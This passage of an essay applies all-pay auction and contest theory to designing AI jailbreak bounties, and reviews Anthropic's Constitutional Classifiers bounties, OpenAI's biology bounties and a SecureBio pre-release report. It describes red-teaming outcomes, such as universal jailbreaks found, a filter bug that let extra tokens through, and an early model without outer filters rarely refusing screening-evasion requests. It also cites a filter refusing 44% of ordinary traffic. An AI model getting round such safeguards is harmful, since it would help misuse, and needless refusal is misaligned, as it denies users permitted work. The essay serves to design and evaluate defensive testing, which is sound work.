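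*Caps on Bidding in All-Pay Auctions* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy, 2006) points out that the game with equal capital also has other equilibria. Suppose each person has 5 units and the reward is 8. In the symmetric equilibrium, each invests 5 with probability 3/8 and each whole amount from 0 to 4 with probability 1/8, so together they invest 6.25 on average. In another equilibrium, one person invests only 0, 2 or 4 while the other invests only 1, 3 or 5, and together they average 5. An average total of 5 could therefore be equilibrium behaviour, even though it would look like underinvestment compared with the symmetric equilibrium.

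Even after the correction, the alternative does not seem to fit the data in this case. *In search of experimental support for an asymmetric equilibria solution* (2007) reexamined the data and rejected the alternating equilibria, both for participants as a group and for individuals.

An organiser should probably not copy the rule that nobody wins the prize in a tie. If A and B each have a limit of 14 and a coin toss breaks ties, both spend 14, for a total effort of 28. If both lose in a tie, spending 14 every time is no longer an equilibrium for them. There are many equilibria instead, with average total effort from 13.2 to 22.3.

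### Language models as players

These results come from experiments in which people, mostly students, chose numbers on a screen, but AI agents may now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews studies of language models in strategic games and reports that none had compared the models with people in an all-pay auction or a lottery contest.

The closest evidence comes from auctions in which only the winner pays. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested five models. A reasoning model bid almost exactly at equilibrium when each bidder knew what the item was worth to them. Three large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, made mistakes, often in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people bid too much, while most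 of the models that deviated from the theory bid too little.

If AI agents behave the same way in all-pay contests, they may overspend less than students do and respond more fully to limits and tie rules. Current models are much stronger than those in the study, which makes near-equilibrium play more plausible. But an agent's owner usually decides how much it may spend, so owners could still overspend or drop out in a contest between agents.

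## Setting the prizes and deciding who may enter

How an organiser should spend prize money depends on what it wants from the testing. As the last section showed, researchers can miss a jailbreak that takes more work than any one of them puts in, even when their total effort is high. But if the model has two separate weaknesses that each take 8 units of effort to find, two researchers who put in 10 units each can find both, provided they look in different places.

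An organiser may care about total effort, the best single attempt, or coverage, meaning how many different flaws the researchers find. A single large prize often suits the first two aims but works badly for coverage, because a prize for the first jailbreak gives researchers no reason to look for a second. An organiser who wants coverage needs to pay separately for each new flaw.

### What a larger prize buys

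Doubling the prize adds almost no testing if one researcher has run out of money and the other has not. Suppose A can spend 20 and B can spend 10. If the prize rises from 30 to 60, A values winning at 70 and B at 60, but total effort rises only from 9.6 to 9.9 by the formulas of Liu and colleagues.

B still cannot spend more than 10, so A has no reason to either. A now spends the full 10 in 83% of contests, up from 67%, and B stays out of 86%, up from 75%. A's expected profit rises from 30 to 60, so A keeps practically all of the extra money as profit.

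The effect of a larger prize depends heavily on the budgets:

| Budgets of A and B | Total effort with a prize of 30 | With a prize of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 20 | 20 |
| 20 and 10 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 20 each | 26.25 | 40 |
| 60 or more each | 26.25 | 55.7 |

Each budget is 20, and an even chance at the larger prize is worth 30 to B, so B always spends everything. Any prize above 40 would have the same effect, so almost 20 of the extra 30 is wasted.

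A larger prize works much better in the lottery contest. With a prize of 30, A spends 9.8 and B spends 7.3, both below their limits. With a prize of 60, B spends its full budget of 10 and A spends 16.5, so total effort rises from 17.1 to 26.5.

### Stipends and credits for the poorer researcher

The organiser could spend the money on B instead. A cash stipend raises B's budget, but B can also keep the money and stay out. If B instead gets credits that can be used only for testing this model, B loses nothing by spending them. The table shows the effect of each when A's budget is 20, B's is 10 and the prize is 30.

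| What the organiser adds | A's average effort | B's average effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 | 1.25 | 9.6 |
| 30 in prize money | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| A cash stipend of 30 for B | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| A cash stipend of 8 for B | 12.6 | 4.05 | 16.7 |
| Credits of 8 for B | 16.3 | 9.25 | 25.6 |

Credits of 8 raise effort more than a stipend almost four times as large. B always uses the credits, so A has to spend more than 8 to have any chance of winning. Above that level the two compete as they did before, with B risking up to 10 of their own. Each unit of credit therefore adds one unit to A's effort and one to B's.

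This works only while A can still outspend B. If B received credits of 11, B could reach 21 and A only 20. A would then stay out 70% of the time, and total effort would be 21.2. An organiser who is unsure of A's budget should give B slightly too few credits rather than too many.

Credits pay only for computing, so they do little for a researcher who is short of time. The organiser also has to know which researcher is poorer, and a rich entrant may pretend to be poor.

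The case for modest credits is weaker in the lottery contest. Credits of 8 raise total effort only from 17.1 to 17.9, because B would have spent 7.3 without them. Credits of 30 would raise it to 34.6, compared with 26.5 from doubling the prize. But the organiser would have paid directly for nearly all of that testing, and might do better to hire B.

### Whom a larger prize might bring in

These calculations assume that A and B are the only entrants and that their budgets stay the same. A larger prize may also attract someone whose budget is close to A's, and adding one such entrant can more than double total effort.

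A larger prize may also attract financial backers. Suppose a backer lends B enough to spend slightly more than A's 20. Before repaying the loan, B can then expect to gain almost 10 from a prize of 30 and almost 40 from a prize of 60. A could also look for a backer, and total effort would rise further if both found one.

There is little evidence on new entrants. Google's large reward increase in 2024 brought in few extra newcomers. Oyama and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, who acknowledged that cutting a reward makes a programme less attractive to some skilled professionals. Before raising a prize, an organiser could ask likely entrants whether money, time or computing is keeping them from entering.

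### One prize or several

With only two entrants, a second prize mostly rewards losing. Suppose the organiser splits 30 into prizes of 20 and 10, and both researchers are sure of at least the 10. B then competes only for the difference of 10, while A competes for 20 because winning also brings A a reputation gain worth 10. Without budget limits, total effort falls from 26.25 under a single prize of 30 to 7.5 under the split.

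*The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three contestants. Two strong contestants each value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, while a weak one values them at 4 and 2. The weak contestant stays out. The strong contestants compete only for the difference of 5 between the prizes and spend a total of 5 on average, although the two prizes together are worth 15 to them.

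However, a second prize can draw in a weaker contestant who values it highly. In some cases, only that contestant expects a profit, because the others care mainly about the first prize.

A partial award works better if researchers have to earn it. Suppose budgets are 20 and 10 again, and the organiser pays 5 to a loser who reaches an intermediate result that takes an effort of 4. B now always spends at least 4, since that guarantees a small profit. Total effort rises from 9.6 to 13.8, for an extra payment of 5. Paying the loser 5 for any attempt at all would only reduce how much more a researcher gets by winning.

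With more entrants, the answer depends on how the cost of effort rises. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) assume that each contestant knows only their own ability. They prove that a single prize maximises expected total effort if each unit of effort costs no more than the last.

A larger first prize encourages all contestants, especially the most able. A second prize encourages contestants of middling and low ability, but the most able try less hard because coming second is no longer so bad. When costs are proportional to effort, the effort lost from the most able always exceeds the effort gained from the rest.

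Splitting the prize money can raise total effort if each extra hour is more burdensome than the last. In one example, three contestants have unit costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If cost is proportional to effort, two equal prizes produce 15% less total effort than a single prize. If cost rises with the square of effort, the best split gives about 63% to the winner and 37% to the runner-up, which raises total effort by about 4% over a single prize.

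*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) reaches a stronger conclusion for identical contestants whose costs rise in this way. Making the prizes more unequal always discourages effort, and so does adding contestants. Moldovanu and Sela mention an earlier result that, when identical contestants have proportional costs, how the prize money is divided makes no difference as long as the last-placed contestant gets nothing.

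Each extra weekend of work is probably harder for a person to give up than the last, so several prizes may suit a contest between people working by hand. An entrant who rents computing at a fixed rate has costs roughly proportional to the amount rented, which favours a single prize.

### When nobody knows whether a jailbreak exists

Researchers may also give up because they come to doubt that there is anything to find. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests in which contestants learn as they go whether success is possible. If the organiser announces each success immediately, it is best to give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. But the organiser can sometimes get more effort by both hiding all successes until the deadline and sharing the prize. In the version that Columbia Business School describes, everyone who succeeds by the deadline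 gets an equal share.

An example shows how this can help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists and, if it does, researchers A and B each have a 50% chance of finding it by the halfway point. A has found nothing by then. If the organiser announces successes and has announced none, A knows that B has failed too and should put the chance that a jailbreak exists at 20%. If successes are secret, A knows only of their own failure and should put the chance at 33%.

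With secrecy alone, A would also worry that B may already have won. Sharing the prize reduces that worry, because A can still collect half. But researchers may keep working on something a rival has already found, although in a jailbreak programme a second success may use a different method.

### Whether to keep out the strongest

Suppose AI agents cut A's cost per unit of effort to 0.4, so A acts as if winning were worth 100. B still values winning at 30 and C at 28, and nobody's budget binds. Che and Gale's formula then gives a total effort of 19.5. B stays out 70% of the time, and C never enters.

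If the organiser bans A, then B and C compete on nearly equal terms, and total effort rises to 27.1. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) discovered this effect in *Rigging the lobbying process*, which studies politicians who want to get as much as possible from lobbyists. Such a politician may gain by excluding the lobbyist who values the favour most. In the jailbreak example, the average highest single effort also rises, from 16.5 to 18.4.

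Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, reply that the organiser should handicap the strongest contestant instead. If A must beat everyone else by just under 70, A adds that amount to their previous effort and B behaves as before, so total effort rises to almost 89.5. A still competes because doing so leaves A a tiny profit.

The handicap works only if the organiser knows how much A and B value winning and A can spend up to 100. A also contributes about 85 of the 89.5, which may not help coverage. Still, the handicap shows that the gain from exclusion depends on the rule that the highest effort must win.

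In the lottery contest, excluding A and leaving only B and C lowers total effort from 25.3 to 14.5. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue more generally that there is no robust theoretical basis for the idea that inequality between contestants discourages effort, at least in contests where everyone chooses effort once. In one class of widely used models, inequality can raise or lower total effort.

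A race to find one jailbreak involves a lot of luck, so an organiser has little reason to ban the strongest researcher, A. A safety programme also benefits from including A, who may know methods that B and C would never find however hard they tried, and a ban would not stop a criminal with equally good tools. If A's resources do discourage others from entering a leaderboard contest, giving B credits or limiting everyone's effort would be less wasteful than banning A.

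### Shortlists

An organiser may also want fewer entrants because it cannot review them all. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which the organiser ranks applicants by ability, admits only the best, and announces the ability of the best applicant it rejected. The finalists know their own abilities but not one another's.

If costs are proportional to effort, a single prize maximizes both total effort and the best single attempt. The size of the shortlist doesn't affect expected total effort, because finalists face stronger rivals and work harder, which exactly offsets their smaller number. When there are many applicants, a shortlist of two maximizes the best single attempt. Suppose the prize is 30 and the most able researcher possible has a cost of 1 per unit of effort. The best attempt then averages about 20 with two finalists, 18 with three, 15.8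 with ten and 15 with no shortlist.

These results assume that the organiser can judge ability in advance. In simulations with quite unreliable rankings, the two-person contest still produced a better top attempt than open entry. But a jailbreak organiser who admits only two people loses the methods everyone else would have tried, so a short list is a poor choice for coverage.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reaches a different result for total effort. In its model, the organiser does not announce the cutoff. The shortlist that maximises total effort contains at most about 32% of a large field, and every finalist except the last-placed one gets an equal prize. The 2026 paper warns that models of this kind often cannot guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so the 2026 recommendations are safer to follow.

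### Rules against junk reports

Most programmes do not rank applicants, but many now make it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues describe how platforms and software projects have responded to a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI:

- Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until they have earned their first payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report. It keeps the money if the report is spam and returns it if the researcher made an honest mistake.
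- Code4rena limits submissions according to a researcher's record, and the Node.js project turns away newcomers who have no record.
- GitHub demands a working demonstration of every flaw.
- The curl project ended its bounty altogether in January 2026.

Such rules can also block good reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed some reports without payment because the company had not proved that the keys could do harm. Proving this would have required an actual attack.

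Oyama and colleagues extend Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between honest and malicious hackers to find out when the rules' benefits cover their costs. They make three main assumptions. Honest experts face a fixed cost to take part, and they join until the expected profit from searching just covers it. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules cost them nothing. The company's reviewing costs are proportional to the honest experts' total search effort.

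The main example has ten attackers, and the company keeps its bounty fixed. When stricter rules raise the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.175 in the model's units, the number of honest experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining expert works about 17% harder, but the experts' combined effort falls by 60%, so attackers find more flaws first.

The stricter rules lower the company's costs only if each unit of search effort creates more than 0.211 in reviewing costs. They raise the company's costs by 1.18 if reviewing is free and lower them by 1.05 if reviewing costs 0.4 per unit of effort. The break-even point is higher for companies that would lose more from a breach.

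An organiser cannot apply the threshold itself, because Oyama and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. If attackers win between 5% and 50% of the races, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. The model also contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. In the main example, a company that can adjust its bounty gains nothing from stricter rules, because it can discourage entry more cheaply by offering less.

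A test they propose is more useful in practice. At worst, attackers find every severe flaw that honest researchers no longer report. A rule is therefore worthwhile if it saves more than the number of lost reports times the cost of a breach. Suppose a rule saves 50 in reviewing and bounties, but the programme loses two valid reports of flaws that would each cost 20 if exploited. The organiser is then at least 10 better off. If the rule saves only 30, the test is inconclusive.

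Even when the model is unreleased, an unreported flaw may still be there at release, so an organiser should prefer rules that deter junk without burdening serious researchers. Suppose a careless AI-written report has one chance in a thousand of winning $30,000. It is worth sending if it costs less than $30 to produce. A $100 deposit, forfeited if the organiser judges the report to be spam, turns that into an average loss of about $70. A researcher with a real jailbreak and a 5% risk of being wrongly judged a spammer would lose only $5 on average.

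A fee that the organiser always keeps is a cruder tool, and in Moldovanu and Sela's example with rising costs, the best such fee for a one-prize contest is zero.

### Planting a flaw for researchers to find

If researchers stay away because there may be nothing to find, the organiser can plant a flaw and offer a prize for it, as *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes. In the paper's model, which builds on *Crowdsearch*, one search can turn up both real and planted flaws.

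One of their examples, scaled to the amounts used here, has two researchers whose private search costs fall anywhere between 0 and 60. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The organiser values finding the flaw at 120 but can promise at most 30 in prizes.

| | All 30 for the real flaw | 20.4 for the real flaw and 9.6 for a planted one |
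|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher searches | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Chance that a given researcher searches | 12% | 22% |
| Chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Organiser's average gain after paying prizes | 5.3 | 6.7 |

(The division printed in the paper, equivalent to 17.1 and 12.9, attracts slightly more searching than is best for the organiser.)

The planted flaw helps because every searcher finds it, so a small prize for it is worth more to a researcher than the same money added to a prize that may never be won. The organiser needs only one planted flaw, and in this model an easy one is best. A prize of 56.5 for the real flaw alone would attract the same amount of searching at the same average cost, so planting a flaw is most useful to an organiser who cannot promise a prize that large.

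A researcher who finds an easy planted flaw may collect the money and stop looking for the real one. The model leaves out this problem because it treats the search for the real flaw as already complete. A harder planted flaw might keep researchers searching longer, but it would also attract fewer of them.

Researchers must also trust that the planted flaw exists. Before the contest, the organiser can publish a cryptographic commitment to a description of the flaw, which keeps the description secret at first but prevents the organiser from changing it later. A notary could do the same job. A zero-knowledge proof is harder to build, but it would convince researchers before they start that a flaw exists, without revealing where it is.

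Gersbach and colleagues also suggest that reviewers first read reports from people who found the planted flaw. This matters when most submissions are invalid, as in one study they cite, where fewer than a quarter were valid. The number of people who find the flaw also shows roughly how many are taking part. An AI developer should presumably plant something harmless, such as a dummy secret in a test copy, rather than weaken a real safeguard.

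*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* considers both planting a flaw only with some probability and adding a paid expert to the crowd. An expert paid a fixed fee searches even if everyone else thinks they can't win the prize.

### A design for $60,000

Suppose an organiser has 60 to spend on testing an unreleased model. It expects A to have a budget of 20 and B to have 10, and it wants as much total effort as possible on one hard target. It could divide the money as follows:

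- 45 for the first universal jailbreak.
- 8 in credits for B, which B can use only on this model.
- 2 for a harmless planted flaw, with 1 for each researcher who finds it.
- 5 for reviewing reports.

The main choice is whether to put the 8 into credits or add it to the prize. The organiser can compare the two under both models of the contest:

| Use of the 53 for the prize and credits | Total effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest |
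|---|---|---|
| A prize of 53 | 9.9 | 25.1 |
| A prize of 45 and credits of 8 | 25.8 | 24.8 |

The credits barely reduce total effort in the lottery contest and more than double it in the all-pay auction, so the organiser can offer them without knowing which model is right. If the organiser has overestimated A's budget and A has only 17, B can outspend A, and total effort in the all-pay auction falls to 17.5, which is still more than with the larger prize.

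The organiser should admit both researchers and ask for a refundable deposit of $100 with each report. It should not offer a consolation prize for taking part. If it cared more about coverage, it could replace the prize of 45 with three prizes of 15 for jailbreaks that use clearly different methods. If it thought the researchers might soon lose hope, it could keep successes secret until the deadline and share the 45 among everyone who succeeds, but the forecasts in the table would then no longer apply.

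## Judging what an unclaimed prize shows

A programme with a hard target will often reach its deadline without a winner. The model may be hard to break, but it is also possible that few people tried, that those who tried ran out of time or money, or that someone succeeded and kept quiet. An unclaimed prize is good evidence of safety only if the organiser can make these other explanations unlikely.

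### The prize as a price

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. The developer offers a standing reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the cost to break must now be at least as high as the reward. Schechter's example was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its encryption keys. By the same reasoning, if nobody claims OpenAI's $50,000 prize, its biology safeguards must cost at least $50,000 to break.

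The argument works for a lone researcher who cares only about average gains and cannot run out of money. If each jailbreak attempt costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time, a success costs 25 on average. With a prize of 30, this researcher would keep trying until an attempt worked.

A researcher with a budget of 10 can try only once, and fails 60% of the time. A second researcher with the same budget may not try at all. If both try, the second wins 32% of the time rather than 40%, because sometimes both succeed and only one can be first. A 32% chance at the prize of 30 is worth 9.6, which is less than the attempt costs. The prize can therefore easily go unclaimed, even though the system costs only 25 to break on average.

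Ozment (2004) also notes in *Bug Auctions* that having to learn a product before searching it keeps some testers away, and that the organiser does not know how many are active. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* points out that if the bounty is too small, people who find something may profit from it in other ways, such as by attacking the company.

Others may wait for a better offer. Schechter wanted the reward to rise over time and expected competition to stop people from waiting, but competition is weaker in a small private programme. When OpenAI doubled its reward on July 9, 2026, the increase also applied to GPT-5.5, which stayed in the programme until July 27. Anyone who found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June could have earned twice as much by waiting until July 9 to report it.

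Even a correct lower bound of $50,000 would be only mildly reassuring. Schechter assumed criminals who compare the cost of an attack with the money they can steal and who cannot spread that cost over many thefts. Someone who wants a biological weapon may not be after money, and once one person has found a universal jailbreak, many others can use it.

### How long a weak system survives

Effort is a better guide than the size of the prize to what an unclaimed prize shows. Suppose a weak system survives a total effort of e with probability exp(−0.1e), so each extra unit of effort cuts its chance of survival by about a tenth. If total effort were certain to be 26.25, the system would survive 7% of the time. With equal budgets of 20, A and B also spend 26.25 in total on average, but because they randomise, the system survives 14% of the time.

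To get the second figure, we average exp(−0.1 × effort) over each researcher's equilibrium strategy. The result is 0.301 for A and 0.476 for B. They choose independently, so we can multiply the two, which gives 0.143. The same calculation works for the other contests:

| Contest between A and B | Average total effort | Survival if effort always equalled the average | Survival with the actual variation |
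|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay, budgets of 14 each | 28 | 6% | 6% |
| All-pay, budgets of 20 each | 26.25 | 7% | 14% |
| All-pay, budgets of 30 or more each | 26.25 | 7% | 15% |
| All-pay, budgets of 20 and 10 | 9.6 | 38% | 41% |
| Lottery contest | 17.1 | 18% | 18% |

A and B spend a third less in the lottery contest than in the all-pay auction with large budgets, but the lottery provides almost as much evidence because their effort is predictable. Predictability also matters when choosing between the two best effort limits in the all-pay auction, which produce similar average effort. A weak system survives 3% of the time under the limit of 17.1 and 8% under the limit of 30 with ties going to B.

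Variation in effort weakens the evidence because the first units of effort are the most informative. A weak system has a 37% chance of surviving an effort of 10, 14% for an effort of 20, and 5% for an effort of 30. If effort is equally likely to be 10 or 30, its average chance of survival is 21%, compared with 14% if effort is certain to be 20. The average is higher because reducing effort from 20 to 10 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of survival, while increasing it from 20 to 30 removes only 9. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which implies that when a curve bends upwards, its average over varying efforts is higher than its value at the average effort.

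Uncertainty about how hard the flaw is to find has the same effect. If the 0.1 in the formula is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, a weak system has a 14% chance of surviving an effort known to be 26.25, instead of 7%. If budgets are also limited to 20, the probability of survival is 20%.

What an organiser should conclude when nobody wins also depends on what it believed before the contest. Suppose it thought the system was equally likely to be weak or unbreakable. If nobody wins, the chance that the system is weak falls from 50% to 13% with budgets of 20 each, but only to 29% with budgets of 20 and 10. An organiser who started at 80% would still be at 62% after the contest with budgets of 20 and 10, so it should not release the model on that evidence.

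If the organiser has measured how much effort researchers made, it can use that figure instead of an average. A and B both spend 20 in a third of contests, and a weak system then survives only 2% of the time. If they spend 10 between them, it survives 37% of the time.

These percentages are an illustration, not a prediction, because the effort figures come from a game in which someone always wins. Researchers who expected the prize to go unclaimed would probably spend less. Ozment rejected the comparison with an all-pay auction on the related ground that a bug hunter can put resources into a search and never find anything to submit.

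The formula also assumes a constant rate of discovery. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate over long periods for ordinary software, but a jailbreak may need a minimum amount of work. If nobody can find it until total effort reaches 30, variation in effort helps, because a fixed total effort of 26.25 always fails, while A and B with budgets of 20 succeed a third of the time.

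### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has published enough about its bounties for us to apply this reasoning to them. The bounties tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that 800 people applied for the first bounty, in 2024, and Anthropic invited 405 participants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

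Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had not found a universal jailbreak.

Based on usage logs, participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $472,000, about 30 times the top prize of $15,000. The hours worked are therefore stronger evidence of robustness than the unclaimed prize.

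If testers find a universal jailbreak once every T hours on average, a system survives H hours of testing with probability exp(−H/T). This probability is below 5% when T is less than about a third of H. The first bounty is therefore good evidence that testers would need more than 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, or more than 1,100 hours using the low estimate of testing time. This calculation overstates the evidence if some hours were less useful than others, and many participants probably tried the same things.

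The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that a model people would want to use could resist jailbreaks. Anthropic tested a more practical version in the same paper, but with automated attacks instead of a bounty.

Whether anyone won also depends partly on the definition of a win. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged an answer. They reasonably did not count this against the filters. An organiser who wants to know whether the whole product is safe should count it, because an attacker benefits whichever part fails.

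In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get through eight questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that hundreds of people had failed.

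The demonstration opened without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid a total of $55,000 to the four who succeeded. The money may have helped, but we can't separate its effect from that of the extra time.

Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally respond to an attack. Both points are fair, but Anthropic can respond only to attacks it notices.

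*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounties with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts a flaw as serious if one attack gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System tested | Queries | Serious flaws | Serious flaws per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
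| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so people could use it, unlike the system in the 2024 result. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. By the same rule as before, that is good evidence only that they would need more than 600 hours, on average, to find one.

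The improvement over the first system in the table is less certain than it appears from the rates. If the final system were no better, we would expect 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 queries, but testers would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. We would expect 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and testers would find none about a third of the time. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the tests.

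The two-stage filter is the clearest example of a system whose prize went unclaimed even though well-equipped people could break it. Bounty participants sent it almost three times as many queries as they sent the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What outsiders can tell about other companies

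OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack the ChatGPT agent. The July 2026 announcement did not say whether anyone had won the original reward. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had won it, but it might also have wanted more applicants or a higher top prize than Anthropic's $35,000, so an outsider should not treat the increase as evidence that the safeguards held.

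In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers, the Future of Life Institute listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security issues, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had none. These five companies offered no prize for jailbreaks, so a lack of paid jailbreak reports from them was no evidence about their models.

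On leaderboards such as Gray Swan's, every prize is claimed, so an organiser can learn instead from the number of breaks and how quickly that number falls as the models improve.

### Scope, vetting and secrecy

Critics say that companies define success too narrowly. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty aimed for a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. However, almost all of the $95,000 that Anthropic paid out in that programme went to jailbreaks that fell short of the top prize.

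Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If a process needs detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. In the bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so an attacker who needed help only with easy steps would do much better. An organiser should therefore set questions that match the help a real attacker would need, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, and report the results for each question.

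*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that OpenAI's general safety bounty requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time, even though an attacker may need only one success. The post gives three possible explanations for the bounty's few payouts: the systems are robust, too few people know about the bounty, or OpenAI is keeping payouts low. It considers the first most likely, but notes that outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why.

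In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic explains that starting with invited researchers would let it refine its process and give timely feedback. Anthropic used an AI model to score applicants for effort, skill and ethics. This vetting probably raised the average quality of the testing, but it may also have excluded people with unusual methods that uninvited attackers could use.

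Secrecy has the strongest justification, because publishing a working method would help attackers. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accordingly gives the lowest discoverability score to a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Under Anthropic's current rules, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they may not reveal the test questions or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's secrecy agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

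However, that is a reason to hide methods, not results. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, tested an unreleased OpenAI model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates on which it received access and describes the versions it tested, including one with the outer biological filters switched off. An early version without those filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

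Every version with full safeguards had refused the same requests throughout, so a bounty hunter with access only to the full product would have seen no sign of the weak inner layer. This case supports Schneier's view in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* that bounties are a reasonable addition to a company's own testers but no substitute for them.

### What to publish

An organiser can publish enough for outsiders to interpret an unclaimed prize without revealing how any attack works. It should start with the number of active researchers and how it defines "active". In Anthropic's first bounty, fewer than half of the people invited met the company's definition. Anthropic's demonstration had 339 participants, the same as the number who passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed.

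The distribution of hours matters as well as the total. The one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's single filter took 100 hours to find, while active participants in the 2024 bounty averaged about 26 hours each. With the same total of 2,000 hours, 20 people who each work for 100 hours might find a jailbreak that 100 people who each stop after 20 hours would miss. The organiser could publish the median hours per person and the hours of the ten most active people, with a margin of error.

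It should also state the budgets it provided: the length of the test, any query quota, free computing, and whether entrants could use automated tools. Anthropic, for example, gives its participants free access to the model. Readers need to know which version of the model entrants attacked, how often it refused harmless requests, and whether the organiser changed it during the test.

A small group of testers that knew it had no other competitors could agree to hold back reports until the reward rose, which Ozment gives as a reason to hide the exact number of testers while a programme is running. Publishing budgets in advance could also discourage poorer entrants. The organiser can avoid both problems by publishing these figures after the deadline, or rounded ones every few months if the programme has no end date.

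Finally, the organiser should report the attempts that came close, including how many questions each one answered and in how much detail. Sharma and colleagues did this for the 2024 bounty. Nine reports got adequate answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none got more than five answers as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the filters. An organiser should therefore have experts read the near misses before publishing the count.
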